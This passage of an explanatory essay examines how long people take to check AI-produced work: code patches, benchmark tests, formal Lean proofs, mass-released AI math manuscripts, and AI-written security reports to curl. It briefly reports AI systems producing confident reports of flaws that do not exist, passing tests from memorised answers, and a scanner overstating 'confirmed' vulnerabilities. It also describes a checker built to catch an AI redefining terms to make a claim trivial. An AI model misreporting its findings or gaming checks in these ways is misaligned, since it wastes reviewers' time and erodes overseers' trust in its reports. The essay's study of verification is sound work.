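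The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without knowing which patches were human. They accepted 68% of them, even though the projects had originally accepted them all. On average, they judged these patches to be about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so most of the objections were probably minor. METR used the 68% as a baseline, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes.

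After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. When METR converted the results into time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that such estimates are less stable here because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

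The maintainers gave a main reason for every rejection. Some changes didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and others had poor code quality, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons differed between models. Claude 4 Opus had hardly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

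The reasons for rejection matter for review time because some faults are much easier to see than others. A maintainer can spot a clumsy or badly placed line by reading it, but she has to know what causes a problem to notice that a tidy change fails to solve it. As models get better at passing tests and following conventions, the faults that remain may be the ones that take longest to find, although METR did not test this. METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would need to write the change themselves, but its post reports acceptance rates, not these times.

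METR does not present the result as a limit on what AI systems can do. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change. The newest model in the study is now a year old, and later ones may do better. METR found only weak evidence that maintainer acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores.

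These changes were all small. The human patches in METR's sample averaged 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in a similar earlier METR comparison.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient, and a reviewer who trusts a test that is too strict will reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks.

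In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, use type annotations in the code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails before the tests check what the code does.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't specify. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems in one change. The benchmark describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three, so AI models often failed even though they fixed the problem they were given.

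Some models passed such tests from memory. The tests for a task in Django, a web framework, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a later version had introduced it. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it examined could reproduce some original fixes or task descriptions in detail, and it has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

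The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. Even if every task outside the audit is sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that between 5% and 10% were flawed. METR asked its maintainers to look at a few changes that had failed the tests, and they found a valid one in only 1 of 27 tasks. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because a test that requires a particular function name is flawed even if every patch METR examined was also wrong for some other reason, and METR did not pick its 27 tasks at random.

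When a test fails, a reviewer therefore has to spend time working out whether the fix or the test is at fault. OpenAI's audit needed at least 828 expert reviews to do this for 138 tasks. That is an extreme case, because a company's own developers can ask whoever wrote the test. But SWE-bench Verified had already been cleaned up in 2024, when three experts checked every task.

### What the reviewer has to understand

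If a reviewer of the `find` patch receives only the two new lines, he has to work out what moved the pointer, which was most of the participants' work. If he also receives the diagnosis, he can check in the code whether `get_comp_type` moves the pointer, whether the program calls it again with the same pointer, and whether the new line restores the pointer in between. Because the diagnosis applies to both signs, he should test `-mtime +2` as well as `-mtime -2`, which would catch the incomplete patch that passed the supplied test. All of this should take minutes, even for somebody who has never seen the code.

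Böhme and colleagues had a similar experience when they ran an automatic repair tool on this bug. The tool produced a one-line change that worked differently from Youngman's. With the diagnosis, the extra tests and the known fixes, they found it easy to see that the change was correct. DBGBench recommends its material for reviewing machine-written patches, saying that it greatly reduces the effort, but gives no measurement of the saving.

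A diagnosis is a weaker certificate than the factors of a number, because it can be wrong and still sound convincing. But programmers seem to agree on the right one. On average, ten of the twelve participants gave essentially the same explanation for a bug. Those who gave a different one rated their confidence at 2.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the majority. The participants agreed less about the repair. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct fix worked on a different principle from the official one. Reviewers who compare a patch with the fix they would have written could easily reject a good one, so they do better to check whether the patch removes the cause.

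Review time also depends on how well the reviewer knows the program. Böhme and colleagues gave the bugs to each participant in random order and found that the more bugs somebody had already worked on in a program, the more likely their next patch was to be correct (a rank correlation of 0.52). Reviewing a patch draws on the same knowledge as writing one, so a maintainer of `find` should need less time than a newcomer to review Youngman's two lines.

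One of the single-line fixes in `grep` is much harder to understand than to read. The program corrupted its own memory at one point in the code and crashed at another far away. The cause was one wrong operator, which participants took an average of 65 minutes to diagnose and repair. Before accepting the fix, a reviewer has to trace the damage from the line that causes it to the line that crashes, or rely on the author's written account of that path.

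## Finding a mathematical proof

Mathematicians sometimes work on a problem for years and then publish a proof of a few pages. Like the one-line `grep` fixes, these proofs are short results of long searches. Some other proofs run to hundreds of pages, and a referee has to be satisfied with every step.

### Two pages after seven years

In 2019, Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture, a statement about yes-or-no functions that had been open for almost thirty years. He had returned to the problem repeatedly since 2012. His paper is six pages long, and the main argument takes up about two of them.

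Earlier work had reduced the conjecture to a question about cubes. A cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners, each with n neighbors. Some sets of exactly half the corners contain no two neighbors. Huang showed that any set of more than half the corners includes at least one corner with √n or more neighbors in the set. On an ordinary cube, for example, any five of the eight corners include one with at least two neighbors among those five.

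His proof uses a table of numbers with one row and one column for each corner. An entry is 1 or −1 if the two corners are neighbors and 0 if they are not. Huang built each table from the one for the next smaller cube. Here I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

```
A(1) = | 0  1 |        A(n) = | A(n-1)     I    |
       | 1  0 |               |   I     -A(n-1) |
```

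Multiplying A(n) by itself gives n times I, because the off-diagonal blocks cancel. The eigenvalues of A(n), the factors by which it stretches certain vectors, are therefore √n and −√n, and half of them are positive. Fewer than half of the corners are unchosen, so by a standard theorem, the matrix left after deleting their rows and columns still has a largest eigenvalue of at least √n. That eigenvalue also can't exceed the number of nonzero entries in the fullest row, which is the number of chosen neighbors of one corner.

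The hard part was finding the right minus signs. They are easy to check once found, like the factor 83 of 8,051. Specialists confirmed the proof within days of its release in July 2019, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it that November.

### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales began working systematically on a proof in 1992 and announced one in 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

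The *Annals* appointed twelve referees. After four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The journal published a shortened version in 2005 anyway. The review took two-thirds as long as the search without reaching a definite verdict, though calendar years are a poor measure of review time because referees have other work.

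Hales responded by starting a project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. He expected it to take about twenty years of labor. The project finished in 2014, after eleven years, and its paper, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017), has 22 authors. The largest part of the machine check took about 5,000 processor hours.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that he had proved the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which says that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems. Helfgott believed he had fixed them, but the argument grew to more than 500 pages. The proof remained in doubt until a formal check confirmed the result in November 2026, thirteen years after the announcement.

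### How a proof assistant works

Lean, which Subercaseaux and colleagues used for the hexagon problem, is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. This example proves that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
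  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The statement, in the first two lines up to `:= by`, is that the expression is at least zero for every real number x with −1 ≤ x. The other three lines prove this by rewriting the expression as (x − 1)²(x + 1) and using the fact that a product is nonnegative if both factors are. A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative because x is at least −1.

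The words `ring` and `linarith` call tactics, programs that fill in routine steps. `ring` does algebra, and `linarith` handles simple inequalities. Tactics can be complicated, and some probably have bugs. But a tactic has to produce a proof made of elementary steps, such as replacing a name with its definition, or concluding Q from P and "P implies Q". Lean's kernel, a small program that implements only the elementary rules, then checks each step. If a buggy tactic produces a wrong step, the kernel rejects it. A user therefore has to trust the kernel but not the tactics, much as the reader of a solver's proof needs to trust only the checker.

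### What a person still has to read

The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement. As with the encoder for Schur number five, a person has to judge whether the statement expresses what its author meant, so a reviewer has to read the two lines before `:= by`. She also relies on Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, for the definitions of real numbers, powers and "≤", which many other theorems already use. She can skip the proof in the last three lines, and she would have no more to read if it were three million lines long.

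Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic had cut the time to 30 hours. At 200 lines an hour, reading the September version would take about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years. The theorem's statement, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, fits on one line of Lean.

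The length of a formal proof also depends on what the proof assistant's library already contains. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's solution to a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős posed about distances between points. The written proof is 18 pages, but a later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because the written proof cites a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A reviewer of the Lean version doesn't have to read the formal proof of that theorem either.

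Definitions need more care, because a mistake in one can make a theorem worthless without making it false. The formal version of the Kepler conjecture represents balls of radius 1 by their centers. It defines a packing as a set of points in which any two different points are at least 2 apart. The theorem says that for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a ball of radius r around the origin contains at most

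(π/√18) × r³ + c × r²

centers. The number π/√18 is about 0.74, and the term with c allows for effects near the boundary.

Suppose the author had confused radius with diameter and written 4 instead of 2 in the definition. The theorem would still be true but easy to prove. Balls of radius 2 around the centers could not overlap, and each has eight times the volume of a ball of radius 1. So at most about r³/8 centers would fit, far below the theorem's bound of 0.74 r³. A proof assistant would accept a short proof of this weaker statement, even though it was labeled the Kepler conjecture. A reader could notice the mistake in the one-line definition, but if she skipped the definition, reading the proof more carefully would not help.

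Some problems are ambiguous before anyone writes them in Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom mention an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, where "density" has several meanings. An AI system disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and the question remains open for a third. Even if all the formal proofs are correct, mathematicians still have to decide which version Erdős meant.

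Review time for a formal proof therefore grows with the length of the statement and its new definitions. These are often short, but a theorem about objects that Mathlib doesn't contain may need pages of definitions, and a reviewer has to read all of them.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial above. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to turn their argument into a Lean proof that compiles. The model found the right factors and returned a correct proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" could have thought the original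 argument was sound.

They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had shown solutions can break down in finite time, and published a paper with Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest result in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the code also use different bounds and different arguments for an estimate about pressure.

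Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code gives no assurance that the paper is right, but they don't say that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

How much this matters depends on what the reader needs. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read its Lean statement, but one who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in her own work has to referee that part of the paper in the usual way.

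### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can find new proofs and write them in Lean. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He picked ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Each AI system gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and may submit either a proof or a disproof.

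People had to check the statements before the runs began. Fifty of them came from a public library of formalized conjectures. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI describes these 18 as fairly simple. But it says that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain, so it was looking for further expert review.

A program called Comparator then decides whether to accept a submission. It checks that the submission proves exactly the agreed statement, rather than something that merely resembles the conjecture, and that the definitions haven't changed, since an AI system could redefine a term to make the claim trivial. It rejects unproved assumptions, including `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Finally, it runs the whole proof through the kernel again, without relying on anything from the AI system's computer. The people running the benchmark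 still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox it runs in. Epoch AI assumes that Lean has some bugs but expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare.

Five models attempted all 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, one in about 15 hours for $218 and the other in about 16 hours for $247. The other four solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

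Nobody had to read a proof to score the 340 attempts in the benchmark run. First Proof, which also tests AI systems on research problems, relies on referees to grade written proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom report that its second round needed 30 expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, which comes to between 78 and 117 reviews. The organizers have to repeat this work for every new system. The referees also judged novelty, exposition and citations, which Comparator does not check.

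Even a counterexample can need a long proof. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that, however slowly a function f grows, there is a graph that needs infinitely many colors, although any part of it with n vertices can be made two-colorable by deleting at most f(n) edges. GPT-6 Astra disproved this with a function for which no such graph exists. To show that the function is a counterexample, it had to prove a claim about every possible graph.

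The Lean statement is only that some such function exists. Adamczewski and Bloom think the argument works for a function that grows roughly like log n divided by log log n, but a reader of the Lean statement alone won't learn this. They write that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" the new proofs. Bloom found it more natural to think about one of them in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and wrote an explanation in those terms. This kind of work isn't needed to accept a result as true, but it still takes an expert's time.

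According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from a fixed procedure and took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time on average.

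About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results have no Lean proof. Quanta Magazine puts the share with formal proofs at about a third, perhaps because it counts differently. OpenAI says that some of the unformalized results could contain errors and promises to correct them quickly. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company calls the manuscripts raw research data, not polished papers.

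OpenAI had been more careful with an earlier release. In August it published ten results, each with a formal proof, in a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the October release because it had found a wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

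Independent checking has covered only part of the rest. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority, which have no Lean proofs. According to Infobae, one mathematician said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another could not understand the manuscript about one of his favorite problems.

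Even deciding what to review takes time. OpenAI published a list of summaries about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, said just going through it was overwhelming. Producing another result takes a few hours of computing, but a specialist checking a result that has no Lean proof has to work through the manuscript.

On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. This proof is much longer, at 1,147 pages. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do, and that they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

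### Reviewing a proof is also a search

A referee who spends months on a long proof delivers a short result, either a report of an error or a statement that she found none. If she reports a wrong sign on page 212, the editor can ask another expert to check that page and what depends on it. If the rest of the argument needs the correct sign, this one error makes the proof wrong as written, although the theorem may still be true and the author may be able to repair the proof.

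No short finding can establish that a written proof is correct. The referee has to examine every step, and her report can't prove to the editor that she did. To confirm a favorable report, another referee has to search the whole proof for errors again. A formal proof avoids this problem because the proof assistant's kernel checks every step, and anyone can rerun the check.

Referees miss errors. Quanta Magazine reports that when the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, so they did not threaten the theorem.

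*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between finding an error and confirming one to reduce how many bad proofs experts have to read. Its system, OSVerify, either rejects a proposed solution or passes it to a human. OSVerify is meant to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while losing very few correct ones, because correct solutions to hard problems are rare.

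OSVerify uses an AI model to look for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter, always with the full text available. Another copy of the model then checks each suspected error separately, 16 times. Each time, it decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the solution or is only a minor flaw. OSVerify rejects the solution if this second copy judges any one error serious often enough.

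Asking a model to judge specific suspected errors works better than asking it whether the whole solution is correct. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the same model scored 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors and 0.68 when it judged entire research-level solutions.

The main comparison is with voting, in which the model judges the whole solution 16 times. The table shows how many wrong solutions each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the correct ones. Nie and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, for all of these results, to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. For the last column, they also trained the model that judges suspected errors.

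| Test | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

To see what this saves, let p be the share of solutions that are correct, R the share of wrong solutions that the system rejects, and L the share of correct solutions that it loses. For every correct solution that reaches them, experts have to review an average of

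1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − L))

solutions. Suppose 5% of solutions are correct and the system loses 5% of those. With the research-level results above, experts would review 13.8 solutions for each correct one after voting, 9.4 after OSVerify and 8.5 after OSVerify with training. Without any filter, they would review 20.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring. Under a stricter limit, where OSVerify had to keep every correct solution on Putnam100, the untrained version could not reject any wrong ones, while the trained version still rejected 85.8% of them.

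Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify, with stronger models, on real research. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they gave it, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions held after revisions. OSVerify also found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over fifty years. Human reviewers and twelve rounds of AI review had missed that mistake, so a favorable report from a thirteenth round would have been weak evidence that the proof was right.

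Experts still have to review the solutions that OSVerify passes. It passed proofs of three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a major research area in number theory, and experts then confirmed them. The benchmark results measure how many solutions experts would have to review, not how many hours they would need. If OSVerify mostly removes solutions with obvious errors, the wrong ones that remain may take longer to review than the average wrong solution, and expert time would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of reviews.

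## Security reports: short findings that are slow to confirm

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program can point to a line of code, much as a referee can point to a wrong sign in a proof, but the program's maintainers then have to work out whether an attacker could ever exploit it. Several people may need hours to confirm or reject a one-sentence claim.

The maintainers of curl have written about this work in unusual detail. curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, with about 176,000 lines of C code and an estimated thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg founded the project and still leads it. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders to report vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit).

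### The cost of each report

*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the bounty had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. The program had received almost 600 reports in six years, and roughly one in seven was genuine. But of the reports received so far in 2025, which arrived at about two a week, only about 5% were genuine. About 20% were "AI slop", machine-written reports of problems that didn't exist.

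Three or four of the seven people on curl's security team review each report, so that they can correct one another. Each spends perhaps half an hour on it, and sometimes up to three hours, for a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. With one genuine report in twenty, the team was spending 30 to 240 person-hours on review for every vulnerability it confirmed. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he says some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project, so a single bad report can take all the time a colleague has for curl that week.

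Many of the reports were also far too long. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025* mentions a 736-line report that could have been 20 lines. At ten words a line and 240 words a minute, reading it takes about half an hour instead of less than a minute. The team received nine reports that week and confirmed one. Some of the others took substantial time to debunk.

### The end of the bounty

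In 2025, Stenberg hesitated to stop paying for reports because this might also drive away skilled researchers. The project ended the bounty anyway on 1 February 2026. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub. The move turned out to be a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026*, says the number of reports fell substantially in between, but he couldn't tell how much of the drop was due to ending the bounty and how much to the move.

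In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that slop had stopped being a problem after the return, although almost every report now involved AI. Reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described genuine vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024. When a reader asked what the project had changed, Stenberg (bagder, 2026) answered that it had changed nothing, but the tools had changed. Better tools probably do explain most of the improvement, since people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

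Better reports reduced the work per vulnerability but not the total. If each report still took as long to review as in 2025, the team now spent only about 10 to 80 person-hours of review per confirmed vulnerability. But by May, more than one report was arriving each day, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). Seven a week would take 10 to 84 person-hours, compared with 3 to 24 for two a week in early 2025. On one Thursday in May, the team received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as in two months two years earlier (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*).

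These hours cover only deciding whether a report is right. For each confirmed vulnerability, someone also has to write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code and publish an explanation. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports, and his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time.

The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that others can help. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, only to spread it among more people. The new rule is practical because, in recent years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of reports as less than high severity, even when it took much longer to decide whether the flaw was real. Reporters almost never understate a problem, so if one calls a flaw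 minor, the team can treat that rating as an upper limit.

### With and without a reproducer

Suppose curl's team receives two twenty-line reports, both claiming that an overlong server reply makes curl write past the end of a block of memory. One reporter includes a script that imitates such a server. The other quotes the line of code that does the writing and explains why the reply could be too long for the block.

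The script is a certificate that the fault exists. A maintainer runs curl against the imitation server, sees curl crash, and uses a standard memory-checking tool to find the line responsible. He should also read the script to make sure that the test is fair, but all of this takes minutes.

Without the script, he has to follow the server's reply through the code himself. A good list of what he has to establish comes from a scan of curl in May 2026 with Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic. Stenberg posted the full report under his username, bagder (2026), as *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06*. A suspected vulnerability had to meet five conditions before it could go on the list of findings:

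- The dangerous value comes from outside the program, for example from the network or a file.
- No earlier check stops it.
- The type of the variable doesn't rule it out. A length that can't be negative can't cause an error that needs a negative length.
- The code is part of a normal build, and a running program can reach it.
- The consequence is specific, such as a given number of bytes written past the end of a named buffer.

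If the reporter only argues that these conditions hold, the maintainer has to verify each of them again, which means repeating most of the reporter's search instead of reading twenty lines. One earlier check that the reporter overlooked is enough to reject the report, but it could be anywhere between the network and the quoted line. If the maintainer finds none, he may have overlooked one too, so he will probably end up writing the script himself.

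A script is useful only if it tests the real program. In one week in September 2025, the curl team received two reports with code that didn't use curl, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*. Such code can crash no matter what curl does, and a maintainer notices this by reading the code rather than running it.

It's FOSS (2026) quotes Stenberg's rule that nobody should report a bug without understanding it and being able to reproduce it. Following the rule used to take a lot of work, because building a reproducer was one of the hardest parts of a researcher's job. Stenberg says building one now takes a prompt or two, and that AI-written reports often include good ones. These reproducers are one way AI systems have made their own findings easier to check.

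### Real faults that are not vulnerabilities

A reproducer shows that a fault occurs, but not that an attacker could gain anything from it. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for security flaws, sent the curl team 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, with reproducers and in many cases patches. After several days of work, the team had reached a first verdict on all of them:

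| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem. Among the reports curl had received earlier in the year, the share was probably just under 60%, since about 43% described ordinary bugs and around 15% vulnerabilities. The reproducers may explain part of the difference, though many other reports had them too. But only 11% of the scanner's findings were vulnerabilities, a lower share than usual, partly because the team had recently raised its requirements for calling something a low-severity vulnerability.

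The finding that was completely wrong included a suggested patch that would have replaced correct code and introduced the vulnerability the finding described.

The Mythos scan had a similar result on a smaller scale. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the security team spent several hours on them. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team accepted only one. Three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. None of the five conditions in the scan report covers whether the documentation warns users about the behavior. The scan had also reproduced two of the five findings by running code, but at least one of those two wasn't a vulnerability, since the team accepted only one finding.

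The fault occurs every time someone runs the reproducer, but the maintainers still have to decide whether it could harm anyone, and for that they have to know how people use the library. Many newer reports involve combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. The maintainers don't always find the decision easy. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then changed his mind and called it just a bug, as he mentions in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026).

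### Looking and finding nothing

The shortest result a security researcher can report is "I looked and found no vulnerabilities." Like the claim that no valid coloring of 161 numbers exists, it covers every case, but it normally comes without a proof, so a reader has to repeat the search or decide how much to trust the result.

Three kinds of evidence can help her decide. One is coverage, a record of where the researcher looked. The Mythos scan report lists 34 areas of curl and marks most of them "clean". The model read about 64,000 of the 178,000 lines (36%) one by one and searched more widely for suspicious patterns. Its instructions were to record negative results so that a restarted scan wouldn't repeat them. A skeptical reader can also use the record to pick a "clean" area and have someone search it again. Without that second search, she can't tell how good the model was at noticing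 faults.

A list of methods shows which kinds of flaw the search could have found. The scan sorted curl's 188 previously published vulnerabilities into eight classes and looked for the same mistakes elsewhere in the code. It also compared the documentation with what the code does, and ran the same tests on versions of curl built with different encryption libraries. These checks make it less likely that a flaw similar to a known one remains, but they are weaker evidence about new kinds of flaw.

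The most direct evidence of skill comes from planted faults. Before the search, somebody adds known faults to a copy of the code without telling the searcher. If the searcher finds 16 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is 80%. Suppose that before the search there was a 50% chance that a module contained one serious flaw. If the search finds no real flaw, the chance that the module contains one is

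(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1/6,

or about 17%. The search has reduced the risk by two-thirds, but one module in six would still have a serious flaw. Even this is optimistic if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones. They probably would be in curl, where years of audits and automated testing have already removed most of the easy bugs.

The Mythos scan did not use planted faults. The closest it came was when one of its methods rediscovered a problem that another had already found. But the same model applied both methods, so it could easily have missed the same fault twice. The scan also included control tests. For example, before relying on results about how curl checks certificates, it confirmed that the relevant encryption library rejected an obviously wrong certificate.

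Later releases show that the scan's short list of findings was a poor guide to the flaws that remained. curl had published 188 vulnerabilities when the scan took place, and Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* gives the total after the October release as 239. Mythos had found one of the 51 new ones, and others may have entered the code after the scan. But at least one was already in the code in 2024 and is not among the scan's five findings. It has an entry from October 2026 in curl's *vuln 8.8.0* (2026), the official list of flaws in a version from 2024. The October release also fixed a high-severity vulnerability, only the third of that severity that curl had published since 2021, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026).

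This is consistent with what Stenberg wrote in May, when he thought the scan was right to find nothing in the most heavily tested parts of curl and expected more bugs elsewhere. A month later, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week-long review of the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. As of *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), the curl team was treating one of them as a vulnerability.

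### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that factoring and Sudoku, common examples of checking being easier than producing, are misleading because they come from NP, where solutions are quick to check by definition. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for some problems that are easy to check, but this doesn't show that checking is easier in general.

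His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. One line that prints a word is enough. The corresponding checking task is to decide whether a given program halts, and no method can do that for every program. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Then somebody could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "doesn't halt". H is wrong about D in both cases, so H can't exist.

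A short program can be hard to check. A few lines of code can go through the odd numbers and stop at the first one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so nobody can say whether the program halts.

In the comments on his post, Wentworth says that checking becomes hard when the checker has to work for every input, especially if an adversary may have chosen the input to fool it. He thinks it's easier to write secure software than to verify that a given piece of software is secure. He also thinks reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem.

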